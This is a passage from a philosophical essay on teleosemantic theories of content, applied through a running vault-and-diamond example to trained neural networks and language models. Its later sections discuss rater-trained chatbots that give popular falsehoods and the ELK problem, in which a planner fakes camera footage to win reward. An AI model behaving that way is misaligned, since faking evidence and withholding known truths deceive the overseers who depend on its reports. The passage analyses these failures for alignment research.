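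### Shea: explaining how a system achieves its outcomes

Papineau's rule requires a consumer, and a brain or a neural network may not contain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mention doubts about whether the model of producers and consumers suits anything as complex as a vertebrate brain. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) does not use this model and instead asks how all the parts of a system together achieve what he calls its task functions. In the central cases, these are outcomes that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival must also have stabilised them.

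On Shea's account, a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. In the frog, the firing of certain cells correlates with a pattern of light and shadow on the retina. That correlation helps to explain how frogs catch flies, but only if we add that the pattern correlates with flies. The correlation between the firing and flies helps to explain it without that addition. This second correlation may well be weaker, but Shea says explicitly that a correlation does not determine content just by being stronger. How distal the content is depends on where the outcome occurs. Frogs catch flies in the world outside them, so on this account the firing represents flies rather than the retinal pattern.

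Shea applies this to ALCOVE, a small neural network, supposing that training has taught it to sort objects into two boxes. Its input units respond to features such as size and brightness, and each unit in its middle layer responds to one particular object. Shea takes a middle unit to represent that object, even though the unit correlates more strongly with the activity of the input units. His reason is that the network sorts by first recognising which object it has and then assigning that object to a category.

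He also offers a practical test, which is to strengthen each of a state's correlations in turn and see which change most improves the system's chance of performing its task function. Weakening the same correlation should do the most harm. The table applies the strengthening half of the test to the vault, with the same figures as before. The alarm "matches" the diamond if it is off when a diamond is in the vault and on otherwise, and it "matches" the image if the same holds for a diamond on screen.

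| | Alarm matches the diamond | Alarm matches the image |
|---|---|---|
| R as it is now | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| R follows the image perfectly | 97.1% | 100% |
| R follows the diamond perfectly | 100% | 97.1% |

Following the diamond perfectly helps the network most if its task is to guard the diamond, but makes it perform worse if its task is to match the image. Shea treats the test as fallible evidence, not a definition, because a backup mechanism, for example, could hide the harm from a weaker correlation. He also accepts some vagueness in the results. The frog's state is indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he does not want to make it more precise than the frog's behaviour requires.

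### Why the history matters

An engineer still has to decide which column of the table applies. Shea argues that observing what a system reliably does isn't enough to decide this, using two imaginary machines that come into being by chance. Catcher reaches for moving objects and catches them. Misser reaches slightly to the side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. A small change inside Catcher would make it behave like Misser. If whatever a system reliably does counted as its success, the altered Catcher would succeed every time it missed an object. We can call those misses failures only if catching objects benefited the system in the past.

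Theories that base content on history face a well-known objection. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself that forms by accident and has no past. On most teleosemantic theories, Swampman at first has no beliefs, although Davidson's friends would notice nothing odd about him. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that people can imagine Swampman having beliefs, much as they could once imagine water that was not H2O, but that the intuition is wrong. Shea replies more modestly that a simple system that began by chance would soon acquire functions by learning, and that a duplicate human may be a different case because of its consciousness or its more sophisticated mind.

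A trained network has a past, but inspecting the network may not reveal it. Imagine two copies of the vault network. In one training run, guards opened the vault each day and rewarded the network if its alarm had been right about the diamond. In the other, the monitor set the reward by comparing the alarm with the image. If no thief came during either run and the camera never failed, the two networks could have received the same rewards for the same behaviour and ended up with identical connection strengths. On Shea's account, R could still be about the diamond in the first network and about the image in the second.

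The owner's intentions complicate this, because Shea also counts deliberate design as a source of functions. If she had the second network built to guard her diamond, its design supports reading its state as about the diamond, while its training supports reading it as about the image. Recording the activations would not help her decide, because both networks have the same activations. She would have to find out what the rewards depended on and what the alarm was for.

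## How many routes to one object change what a state is about

In both of those training runs the network had a single camera, so the diamond could affect it only through one image. Dretske's bacteria are similar, because only the pull of the magnetic field guides them to the oxygen-poor sediment. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske held that nothing determines whether they represent the sediment or the field, and he said the same of a worm that detects light with a cluster of sensitive cells under its skin. An organism with only one way of detecting something has, in a phrase Garson quotes, "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

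The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical bacteria that can also find the sediment with light sensors. Suppose that either signal alone, the downward pull of the field or dim light, puts a bacterium into the same internal state R and sends it downwards. Then R is not about the field, because dim light produces it even when the field points elsewhere. Nor is it about the light, because the field can produce it without dim light. That seems to leave only the sediment. But R could still be about the presence of either signal, since every occurrence of R follows a downward pull or dim light, and bacteria that benefited from detecting the sediment did so by detecting one or the other.

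### Three sensors and a vote

We can calculate how much the extra routes help when the vault has three sensors: a camera, a scale under the plinth and a probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat. Each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the diamond is there half the time. R appears when at least two sensors indicate a diamond.

R matches the diamond whenever at least two sensors are right. R differs from the camera only when the other two sensors both disagree with the camera, which happens when the camera is the only sensor that is wrong or the only one that is right.

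```
R matches the diamond: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972
R matches the camera:  1 − (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.910
```

R now follows the diamond more closely than it follows any one sensor. It carries 0.82 bits of information about the diamond and 0.56 bits about the camera's report. With one camera that was impossible, because the image screened off the diamond from R. Here the diamond can also affect R in two other ways, so when the camera reports a diamond, R appears 99% of the time if the diamond is there and only 19% of the time if it is not.

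Three yes-or-no readings allow 256 different conditions on the sensors, such as "the camera and the scale both read yes" or "exactly one sensor reads yes". All but one of these conditions match R less often than the diamond does, at most 95.5% of the time. The exception, "at least two sensors read yes", matches R 100% of the time because it is the rule that produces R.

This condition is a disjunction of three pairs of positive readings: camera and scale, camera and heat probe, or scale and heat probe. Some of the probabilistic theories that Roche and Sober tested could reject "cat or fox" as the content of Joan's belief, because a cat alone was more likely to produce the belief than "a cat or a fox" was. That reasoning fails here because each pair makes R certain, and so does the whole disjunction, so no pair is a better candidate for the content than the whole.

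The diamond's lead over the single sensors also depends on the sensors failing independently. A thief who takes over the cable carrying all three readings makes the sensors fail together. In the middle row of the table, all three fail together 5% of the time, and separate faults bring each sensor's total failure rate back up to 10%.

| How the sensors fail | R matches the diamond | R matches any one sensor | R matches "at least two say yes" |
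|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 97.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Half of each sensor's errors are shared | 94.2% | 95.3% | 100% |
| All errors are shared | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

When the sensors share half of their errors, the state again tracks each sensor more closely than it tracks the diamond. When they share all of their errors, three sensors are equivalent to one. Three cameras pointed at the same glass copy of the diamond would all be wrong together, so an engineer who counts sensors learns little unless she also knows what makes them fail.

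### Learning new routes

Dretske's answer to the disjunction was that some animals can add to it by learning new cues. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and can learn by association to enter the same state when it smells one. If the state meant "snake-like sight or snake-like sound" at first, its content would have to change when the rat learned the smell, and again whenever it learned another cue. Dretske concluded that if the state has one content throughout the rat's life, the content must be the snake.

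The same shift happens in the vault example. Suppose the network learns to use two more sensors, as reliable as the others, so that R follows the majority of all five. R's match with the diamond rises from 97.2% to 99.1%, while its match with the old condition, "at least two of the first three sensors read yes", falls from 100% to 97.6%. A new condition, "at least three of the five sensors read yes", fits perfectly. Some condition on the sensors fits R perfectly at any moment, but no single condition does so both before and after the learning. Closeness of fit still doesn't favour the diamond, because even before the learning the new condition matched R 97.6% of the time, slightly more often than the diamond did.

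Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that a rat acquires no more routes once it dies, so the list of stimuli that its state came to respond to is then complete. Much the same is true of a network once its training has stopped and its connection strengths are fixed. Loewer suggested that Dretske might appeal to the routes an animal *could* have learned, but he wasn't sure this would work. One difficulty is that a rat could also have learned to respond to rubber snakes or a bell. If we count only the possible routes that lead to snakes, we have already assumed that the state is about snakes.

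Garson has a better reply, though he gives it to the slightly different objection that Dretske simply stipulates that only the unchanging content matters. On teleosemantic theories, content depends on function. Kangaroo rats share a mechanism for producing the state in response to whatever stimuli the association process picks up, but no mechanism with the function of producing it in response to sights, sounds and one particular smell. Any finite list of stimuli is therefore the wrong content even for one rat on one day, and it makes no difference that the rat will eventually die.

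This rules out the lists, but "whatever stimuli the association process picks up" also describes something proximal. We still need a reason why the state doesn't mean "one of the stimuli I have learned to respond to is present". The best answer seems to be that the association process was useful to rats because the stimuli it picked up came from snakes. That is a good answer, but it depends on why selection kept the process, not on how many routes the process can add.

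Another question is whose function counts. Dretske thought that learning gives states functions. If so, a rat that has learned the smell of snakes may have acquired the function of responding to that smell, whatever the rest of its species does. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) counts changing response functions as one of two fundamental problems for Garson's version of Dretske's theory, along with what he calls the empirical problem.

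Dretske's account also requires learning to be more reliable than it really is. A rat that is still learning will sometimes respond to a shed skin, so its state does not indicate snakes, in Dretske's strict sense, even during the period that was supposed to fix its content. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, makes this objection and adds that relaxing the requirement brings the original problem back. A bird's state might correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, each to some degree, and reinforcement was sensitive to all of them. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise argues that appealing to learning and unchanging meaning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

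Buckner keeps the idea that learning fixes content but looks at the direction of the learning. On this theory, a state is about whatever it reliably tends to carry better information about as the learner corrects its own failed predictions. As the vault network learned to use its fourth and fifth sensors, R came to track the diamond more closely and the old vote less closely. If the network made this change in response to its own errors, the theory favours the diamond over the old vote as what R is about. The theory also allows R to be mistaken early on, because the network need not yet be good at detecting what it is getting better at detecting. It is less helpful when a fake satisfies every sensor that the learner has or could come to use, because no prediction then fails.

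None of this helps explain innate perception. If distal content requires learning, a state that an animal has from birth and never learns to associate with new stimuli cannot misrepresent a distal object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausible, partly because some psychologists think that even some core concepts are innate. By 1988 Dretske no longer thought that all content requires learning, though he still thought this of content that can explain behaviour. That left him without an account of how innate perceptual states come to be about distal things.

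### Constancy mechanisms

Peter Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) offers an account that doesn't require learning. It starts from Neander's theory and adds that the system producing a perceptual state must contain a constancy mechanism, which keeps the state the same when the sensory input changes but the object's property does not. For example, a tennis ball coming towards you seems to stay roughly the same size while its image on your retina grows, and a sheet of paper looks white both in daylight and in a dim room.

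Toads have size constancy too. In a passage that Balthazar quotes, Schulte notes that an elongated object 1 cm high normally sets off the toad's T5(2) cells whether its retinal image is 2° or 32° high. (These correspond to distances of about 29 cm and a little under 2 cm.) Schulte looks for the cause that is present in all normal situations, meaning those in which this response helped the toad's ancestors. A small elongated object was present in all of them, while the retinal pattern varied. He concludes that the system's function is to respond to the object and not to any particular pattern.

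The word "particular" matters, because "one of these many patterns" was also present every time. Schulte therefore adds that the content is the most natural of the normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate one, meaning the nearest to the state. In his potassium example, this makes the toad's state about a red speck rather than a potassium-rich snack. Preferring the nearest cause would make the state about a retinal pattern if naturalness had not already ruled those patterns out, so Schulte's theory depends heavily on naturalness.

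Garson thinks Schulte has narrowed Dretske's idea without giving a reason. Dretske's argument works for any system that turns many different inputs into one internal state, including a rat that can see, hear or touch the same snake. The standard examples of constancy mechanisms each involve only one sense. Schulte could reply that he meant to explain only perceptual states, and Garson grants that the disagreement may then depend on how much one values a general theory.

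His other complaint is more damaging. He says the naturalness condition gives the right answer but is ad hoc, because it doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content and Schulte needs it only because the theory gives the wrong answer without it. Dretske merely pointed out that some animals can learn new routes, so no finite list of routes fits them.

Statistics may offer a reason to prefer the less disjunctive content. The Akaike Information Criterion compares models by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter, because a model with many parameters tends to fit accidents in old data and predict new data badly. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, use it to compare hypotheses about what a state means. A simple hypothesis on which the animal is sometimes wrong can be expected to predict better than a complicated one on which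 it never is. However, they say explicitly that they are asking what counts as *evidence* that a state has some content, not what *makes* it have that content. Their argument could justify a biologist in preferring "small elongated object" to a long list of retinal patterns, but Schulte needs the list to be the wrong content even if nobody is comparing hypotheses.

### Constant light and changing light

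Balthazar raises two objections that would remain even if naturalness were well motivated. In the milder one, the members of a species have a visual system capable of constancy, but for many generations they live where they don't need it. Objects of a certain colour are always in the same light, so they send the same light to the eye. Natural selection favours the visual system under these conditions. Later the lighting begins to vary, and the animals' internal state still tracks the object's colour. But on every occasion that explains why selection kept the system, the same proximal pattern was present along with the colour. The colour and the pattern both pass Schulte's test for a normal cause, so the capacity for constancy gives no reason to say that the state is about the object rather than the pattern.

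Balthazar calls this an invariant proximal history and contrasts it with a variant one, in which the light changed, the ancestors used their capacity, and many different proximal patterns led to the same state. Schulte's argument begins to work only in the variant history. Balthazar considers this a minor complaint, since Schulte could amend his theory or accept that animals with an invariant history lack determinate distal content. But the complaint changes what a biologist would have to look for, because testing living animals under varied light shows what their visual system can do but not what their ancestors used it for.

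The other objection applies even if the light did vary. A scene might have two surfaces, a white one (A) that reflects all the light falling on it and a middle-grey one (B) that reflects half. The visual system receives only the reflected light, which is the amount falling on a surface multiplied by the share it reflects. If the illumination halves, A sends the eye as much light as B did before, so a system that responded to absolute amounts would now see A as grey.

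According to an early theory of how vision copes with this, the brightest region in view looks white and the other regions look darker in proportion. The table shows such a system at three moments in Balthazar's example, in arbitrary units.

| Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A, correctly |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A, correctly |
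| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B, wrongly |

Between the first two moments, the light from A halves, but A remains the brightest region and the state that goes with white stays the same. So something proximal *was* present every time the state was right, namely that light from this region was the brightest in the array. At the third moment, uneven lighting means the white surface is no longer the brightest region, and the state follows the brightest region.

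Real colour vision is more complicated, and the brightest-region rule would fail in most natural scenes. Balthazar replies that many models of colour constancy share the rule's basic design, because they use some stable feature of the incoming light to estimate the colour of surfaces. This seems right, and the vault example suggests why that design should be hard to avoid. If R depends only on what the sensors report, then some condition on those reports must hold whenever R appears, such as "at least two are positive" in the vault or "brightest in view" here.

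The colour case is harder for Schulte than the vault because "brightest in view" is a relation between regions rather than a list, and Balthazar points out that many philosophers count some relations, such as distance in space and time, among the most natural properties. Balthazar also disputes the possible reply that a surface's colour is more natural because it belongs to the surface alone. In many materials, colour depends on which light the electrons absorb, and an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap to a vacant higher energy level, which is also a relation. If we instead define colour as a surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, it looks disjunctive, because very different physical structures can produce the same disposition.

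This second answer is weaker than the first because philosophers disagree about whether having many physical bases makes a property unnatural, as Balthazar acknowledges, and because the chemistry concerns only colour. A worm's length does not depend on electrons in that way. Still, Schulte has to show that the distal property is *more* natural than its proximal rival, and he has not shown this for colour.

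### Variation during selection

A constancy mechanism or a second sense can therefore help make a state about the object, but only if the routes to the object varied while selection or learning was shaping the state. A proximal cause that was sometimes missing when the response succeeded is then a poor candidate for the content, but one that was always present remains a candidate, even if the system could have succeeded without it.

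Suppose the vault's owner trains a network with all three sensors connected, and their readings never disagree. "The camera reads yes", "at least two sensors read yes" and "a diamond is there" may have been true on the same occasions throughout training. The network may have learned to outvote a faulty camera, but it never had to, so its history gives no more reason to think R is about the diamond than training with one camera would have given. Better sensors make it more likely that the readings never disagree. If each sensor has a 10% error rate, the three disagree on 27% of occasions, but at 1% they disagree on only about 3%.

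The owner can make the sensors disagree, for example by covering the lens while the diamond is in place or by resting a lead weight on the scale when it is gone. She could also keep one sensor out of training and later check whether R agrees with it. The disagreements count against reading R as being about the camera or the scale alone. Whether they also count against reading it as "at least two sensors are positive" depends on what happens when two sensors are wrong together. If guards check the vault and the network loses reward in those cases, training has favoured the diamond over the vote. But if the monitor computes the reward by majority vote from the same three readings, the network earns full reward whenever two sensors are wrong together, and nothing in its training favours the diamond.

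## What training selects for in artificial networks

Training plays the part for an artificial network that natural selection plays for toads. The training program computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs were, and adjusts each connection strength slightly to reduce it. If the program uses a reward instead, it adjusts the connections to increase the reward. Unlike evolution, which selects among existing variants, this procedure repeatedly adjusts a single network. Even so, patterns of activation that help reduce the loss tend to persist, and Shea counts learning from feedback among the processes that can give a state a function. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the training of language models meets the teleosemantic requirement of a history of selection.

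A program computes a loss from numbers, so it can't compute one from a diamond itself. Those numbers have to come from a particular link in the chain, and three common kinds of training use different links.

| Aim of training | What the loss or reward depends on | An error that costs the network nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word or video frame | The word or pixels that came next | Repeating a falsehood that people often write |
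| Satisfy human raters | The raters' verdicts | Giving a false answer that the raters believe |
| Achieve a result in an environment | Whatever measures the result | Producing a result that only the instrument registers |

### Predicting what people write

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of its training, called pre-training, it does this for a vast collection of human writing. The loss for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over many passages with the same beginning, this comes to

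```
average loss = − Σ q(w) × log2 p(w)
```

where p(w) is the model's probability for the token w and q(w) is the share of those passages in which w comes next. The average is lowest when p equals q, so the best possible model reproduces the habits of writers, including their mistakes. Suppose that 70% of sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra and 30% with Sydney. A model that copies these shares has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that puts 99% on Canberra, the right answer, and 1% on Sydney has a loss of 2.00 bits.

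Predicting video is similar. While the thief's recording runs, a model that predicts the vault camera's next frame does best by predicting yesterday's footage.

A pre-trained model's states may be about text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), Mallory reaches a conclusion of this kind about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in such systems. Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to one algorithm that produces embeddings, and argues that the embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe how things are and direct behaviour at the same time. They describe the contexts in which words appear, so the embedding for "diamond" would concern the sentences in which "diamond" turns up, not gems.

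*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) extends the point to later stages of training. It argues that human feedback still only settles which tokens the model should produce, so any beliefs the model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. This doesn't seem to follow, because a toad's outputs are all muscle movements and nobody infers that toads represent only muscles. What a model represents depends on why training kept some outputs and not others.

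Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that even pre-training can sometimes give an internal state content about the world. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader things it achieves by predicting tokens. Because people can describe one state of affairs in a huge number of ways, a model that tracks the state of affairs needs fewer parameters than one that memorises the descriptions, and training should favour it. They make this claim tentatively and for limited domains, and their clearest case is models trained on records of board games.

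The argument gives a good reason to expect states that carry information about the world, but it is less clear that those states represent the world. By Shea's test, a correlation fixes content if it explains success without relying on a further correlation. Success in pre-training means predicting a token correctly, and a state's correlation with the world explains that only if what people write also correlates with the world. A pre-trained model that tracks the world does so as a means of predicting text, unlike the toad, which responded to retinal patterns as a means of catching worms.

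Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a case in which training could still favour states about the world. If the text so far suggests a writer with a poor grasp of geography, a model might start from the actual capital of Australia and then adjust its answer away from the truth to match what that writer would say. One state would track the facts and another would track the writer's ignorance, and the model could use the first for both encyclopaedias and bad exam papers. Another model could get the same results from word statistics alone, so Williams treats the case as a possibility that experiments would have to check.

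### Structures that match the world

Some researchers infer that a model represents the world when its internal states resemble the world. For instance, words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activation in a model. Abdou and colleagues, whose work Williams discusses, found a modest but statistically significant match between these patterns and a standard map of how people see colours. Such a match is a structural correspondence, meaning that relations among the model's internal states mirror relations among things outside it.

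Structural correspondences are very common, and many are accidental. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that would have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. Williams therefore holds that a correspondence can fix content only if the system exploits it. This requires that the network's later processing be sensitive to the internal relations, and that its success at its task depend on how well those relations match the thing outside.

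There is some evidence for the sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues found that a model asked for the capital of Poland added a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same list while the model processed "China", its answer tended towards "Beijing". Adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is at most part of the mechanism.

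The requirement about success raises the distality problem again in a new form. The way people use colour words has a structure that resembles the structure of the colours themselves, because people talk about colours they see. A model could be exploiting its match with word use, and its match with the colours would then be a by-product. To find out, Williams proposes a version of Shea's practical test, in which researchers would adjust the activations to fit one structure or the other more closely. This requires cases where the two structures differ. Australia may be one, if "Australia" appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital.

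Chen and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They found directions in two models' activations that correlated with latitude and longitude, then shifted a city's activations away from its true position. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams has two reservations. First, the researchers measured whether the models gave the true word, but the models were trained only to predict text, so the fair measure was whether they gave the most likely word. Second, the researchers did not test the rival structure, the statistics of place names.

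### Ratings by people

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the training after pre-training. Their theory requires an internal state to carry information about something in the world and to have been kept because it carried that information.

For the first condition, they point to the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others. A language model is connected to things through testimony in the same way. Williams notes that people constantly use words for things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This difficulty seems smaller for whole statements, since people write that Canberra is the capital of Australia largely because it is.

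The second condition is harder to meet. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts something like the causal link but doubts that models acquire functions directed at the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives models such functions. The model produces several answers to a question, and people rank them by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. On this argument, states that helped to produce true answers persist because they carried information about the facts. When such a model says something false, it has failed at one of its functions and so misrepresents. It need not be accurate very often, just as the vervets' call could mean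 "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes mostly set it off.

Williams agrees that this changes the model's task. He imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet and nobody has retrained the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is right if the model's task is to predict what people write, but wrong if its task is to answer truthfully.

A rater who had missed the news would approve of "Warsaw" too. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning (the further training that follows) redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express these in text and in their ratings. The paper adds that a system may be able to understand things without having states directed at the world. In *How Do We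 Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language, and their connection to the world comes from the raters.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that most people came to think about uranium by borrowing too. That would answer the complaint about the causal link, but not settle the dispute over selection. In a footnote, they describe traditional worries about the determinacy of content as "misguided", at least for theories meant to explain how a system works. But whether a state is about a fact or a rater's belief about it is a question about determinacy. Their argument makes it plausible that training can involve the world, but does less to show that a given state is about the fact rather than the belief.

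### Pictures, games and robots

In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera alone does not enable a model to represent objects, because a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history "to represent more than patterns in pixel space". Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Its loss depends on whether a picture and a caption were paired in the training data. If someone had captioned the thief's footage "a diamond in a vault", matching the two would have reduced CLIP's loss.

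They extend the argument with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, which records everything people sense and do. A model that learned to predict its recordings would have far more information about the world than any language model, but they hold that this would not be enough to make the model's states about the world. Their treatment of CLIP is in some tension with their argument about pre-training. If tracking a state of affairs is an efficient way to predict the many sentences about it, it should also be an efficient way to match the many pictures of it to their captions.

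Connecting a network to a robot changes what the network's states mean only if the robot's successes and failures change the network. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nothing that happens to the robot alters the language model, so on this account its states mean what they meant before. Newer models such as RT-2 are trained further to link images and instructions to movements, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of these models' states persist because they help to bring about physical results. That depends on how the model is trained, though. If it learns by copying recorded demonstrations, its loss measures how closely it matches the recorded movements, regardless of whether the robot completes the task.

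Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning. In supervised learning, the training program supplies the correct output for each input. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned this way from labelled pictures, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the network receives only a reward, and its outputs affect what it encounters later. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, took in the screen's pixels and received the game score as its reward.

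DQN learned an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it changed the estimate in proportion to an error:

```
error = reward + γ × Q(next situation, best action there) − Q(s, a)
```

Here γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the vault is dark and a network can switch on a lamp. This earns nothing immediately, but the best action in the lit vault has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for switching on the lamp is 2, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so that estimate goes up. In this way, actions that make a reward possible get credit for it. AlexNet only classifies images, but Butlin argues that systems trained in this way are agents in a minimal sense, because they produce outputs for the sake of what those outputs lead to.

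Butlin's contrast is about what a system pursues, and it does not solve the distality problem. In a video game, the score is part of the game, so the result and its measure can hardly differ. But the vault's monitor checks only the image, so this kind of learning would credit any action that put a diamond on the screen, whether the network had switched on a lamp or propped up a photograph of one.

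### What designers and users intend

The 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes explaining the functions of AI systems without appealing to training. AI systems are tools, and tools have functions because people design, deploy or use them for something. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

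The paper argues that a network's internal states can have functions even though the engineers don't know what those states do and so cannot have intended anything for them. Its example is Roman marine concrete, which lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming those structures, because that is how they contributed to what the concrete was for. By the same reasoning, an internal state has the function of doing whatever it does to help the system serve its purpose.

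The deployment account fits the way engineers work, since they usually want to know how a model does the task they are using it for, whatever happened during training. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that is only pre-trained but, by coincidence, has exactly the same connection strengths as a fully trained one. They say the first model's states would have only the contents that pre-training could give them. But on the deployment account, the two models' states would have the same content if people used the models for the same thing.

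But the account also lets content change when nothing in the network does. The vault's owner might use the network to guard her diamond while a film studio uses a copy to check that a glass prop looks right on camera. The owner's R would be about a diamond, and the studio's R would be about an image. That may be acceptable for a tool, but it makes R's meaning less like that of a thought and more like that of the variable in the alarm software, which stood for whatever its engineers had decided.

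### Raters who are sometimes fooled

Suppose that developers fine-tune a chatbot on questions with two possible answers. A rater gives an answer one point if she thinks it is true and no points otherwise. If a share f of the raters are wrong about some question, then on average

```
the true answer earns   1 − f
the false answer earns  f
```

A true answer gets more reward as long as fewer than half of the raters are wrong about that question. So how often raters make mistakes matters less than whether they make the same ones. Raters are wrong 10% of the time in both rows of the table.

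| Raters' mistakes | Points for always giving the true answer | Points for always giving the answer most raters believe |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered evenly over all questions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All on the same tenth of the questions | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument holds up well when the raters' mistakes are scattered. One verdict in ten is wrong, but the true answer to every question still earns the most reward on average. But "what most raters believe" fits the rewards equally well, just as "at least two sensors read yes" always fitted R when the vault had three sensors.

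When the raters share the same mistakes, training favours false answers on a tenth of the questions. It is hard to argue that the states behind those answers persisted because they carried information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to domains where the ratings emphasised factual accuracy, and it could naturally be restricted further, to questions on which raters could tell what was accurate. Williams's account needs the same restriction. He denies that pre-training aims at truth because it would not register a likely but false continuation as an error, but ratings don't register a false answer as an error when every rater believes it. His experiment can't settle the matter alone, because moving the activations towards the facts would make the chatbot more accurate on those questions but less popular, and someone must first decide which of these counts as success.

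The view that fine-tuned states are about human beliefs fits the shared mistakes best, but it is not obvious why the states should be about beliefs rather than the reward model's score or the facts. The final stage of training uses the score, and the reward model can misjudge what raters would say. If a state is about whatever the reward depends on most directly, fine-tuned states are about the score. One could reply that the reward model only stood in for the raters. But the raters were there to judge what was true, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the states are about the facts.

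On the deployment account, a false answer is a failure if people use the chatbot to learn facts, no matter how many raters liked it. Most users would want that verdict. The account works less well for an internal state that tracks which falsehoods raters will accept. Such a state does not help the chatbot answer truthfully, so it has no deployment function and apparently no content. Yet an engineer trying to predict the chatbot's failures would want to know what the state tracks.

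The false answers also don't show how the chatbot arrives at them. One chatbot might have a single state that tracks popular opinion. Another might have one state that tracks the truth and a second that tracks the raters' mistakes, and combine the two, much as Williams's model does when it imitates a bad geographer. Raters would give both chatbots full marks, but the second chatbot would have the true answer in its activations while it gave the false one.

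## The diamond, the camera and the reporter in eliciting latent knowledge

A chatbot that gives a false answer while its activations contain the true one is a small case of a problem that Christiano and colleagues named eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, in 2021. The problem is how to train a model to report what it has worked out about the world when nobody can check the answer. Their example is the vault, but in their version both a thief and the AI system guarding the diamond may fool the camera, even though nobody designed the system to do so.

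### How the planner comes to fake the footage

The vault's machinery is too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs it in three steps.

1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries them out.
2. A second model, which has learned from people's ratings of such footage, scores how good the forecast looks.
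3. A planner searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

The diamond affects these steps only through the footage. Suppose a skilled thief is on the way and the planner considers 1,000 plans. Ten keep the diamond safe, 40 lose it but leave footage that would satisfy anyone, and the other 950 lose it in ways people would notice. The planner gives the first 50 the same score, so if it picks one of them at random, the diamond is gone four times out of five. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the planner searches for footage that looks good, and faking the footage may be easier than stopping a good enough thief.

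The owner would be much better off if she could ask the predictor whether the diamond will still be there. The predictor outputs only video, so Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in words. Training the reporter requires correct answers, so they start with easy cases, in which a weak AI system operates the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious. People label each case after seeing the footage and the system's actions. Christiano and colleagues hope the reporter will also answer honestly in harder cases.

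### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either of two reporters. To define them precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The people's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

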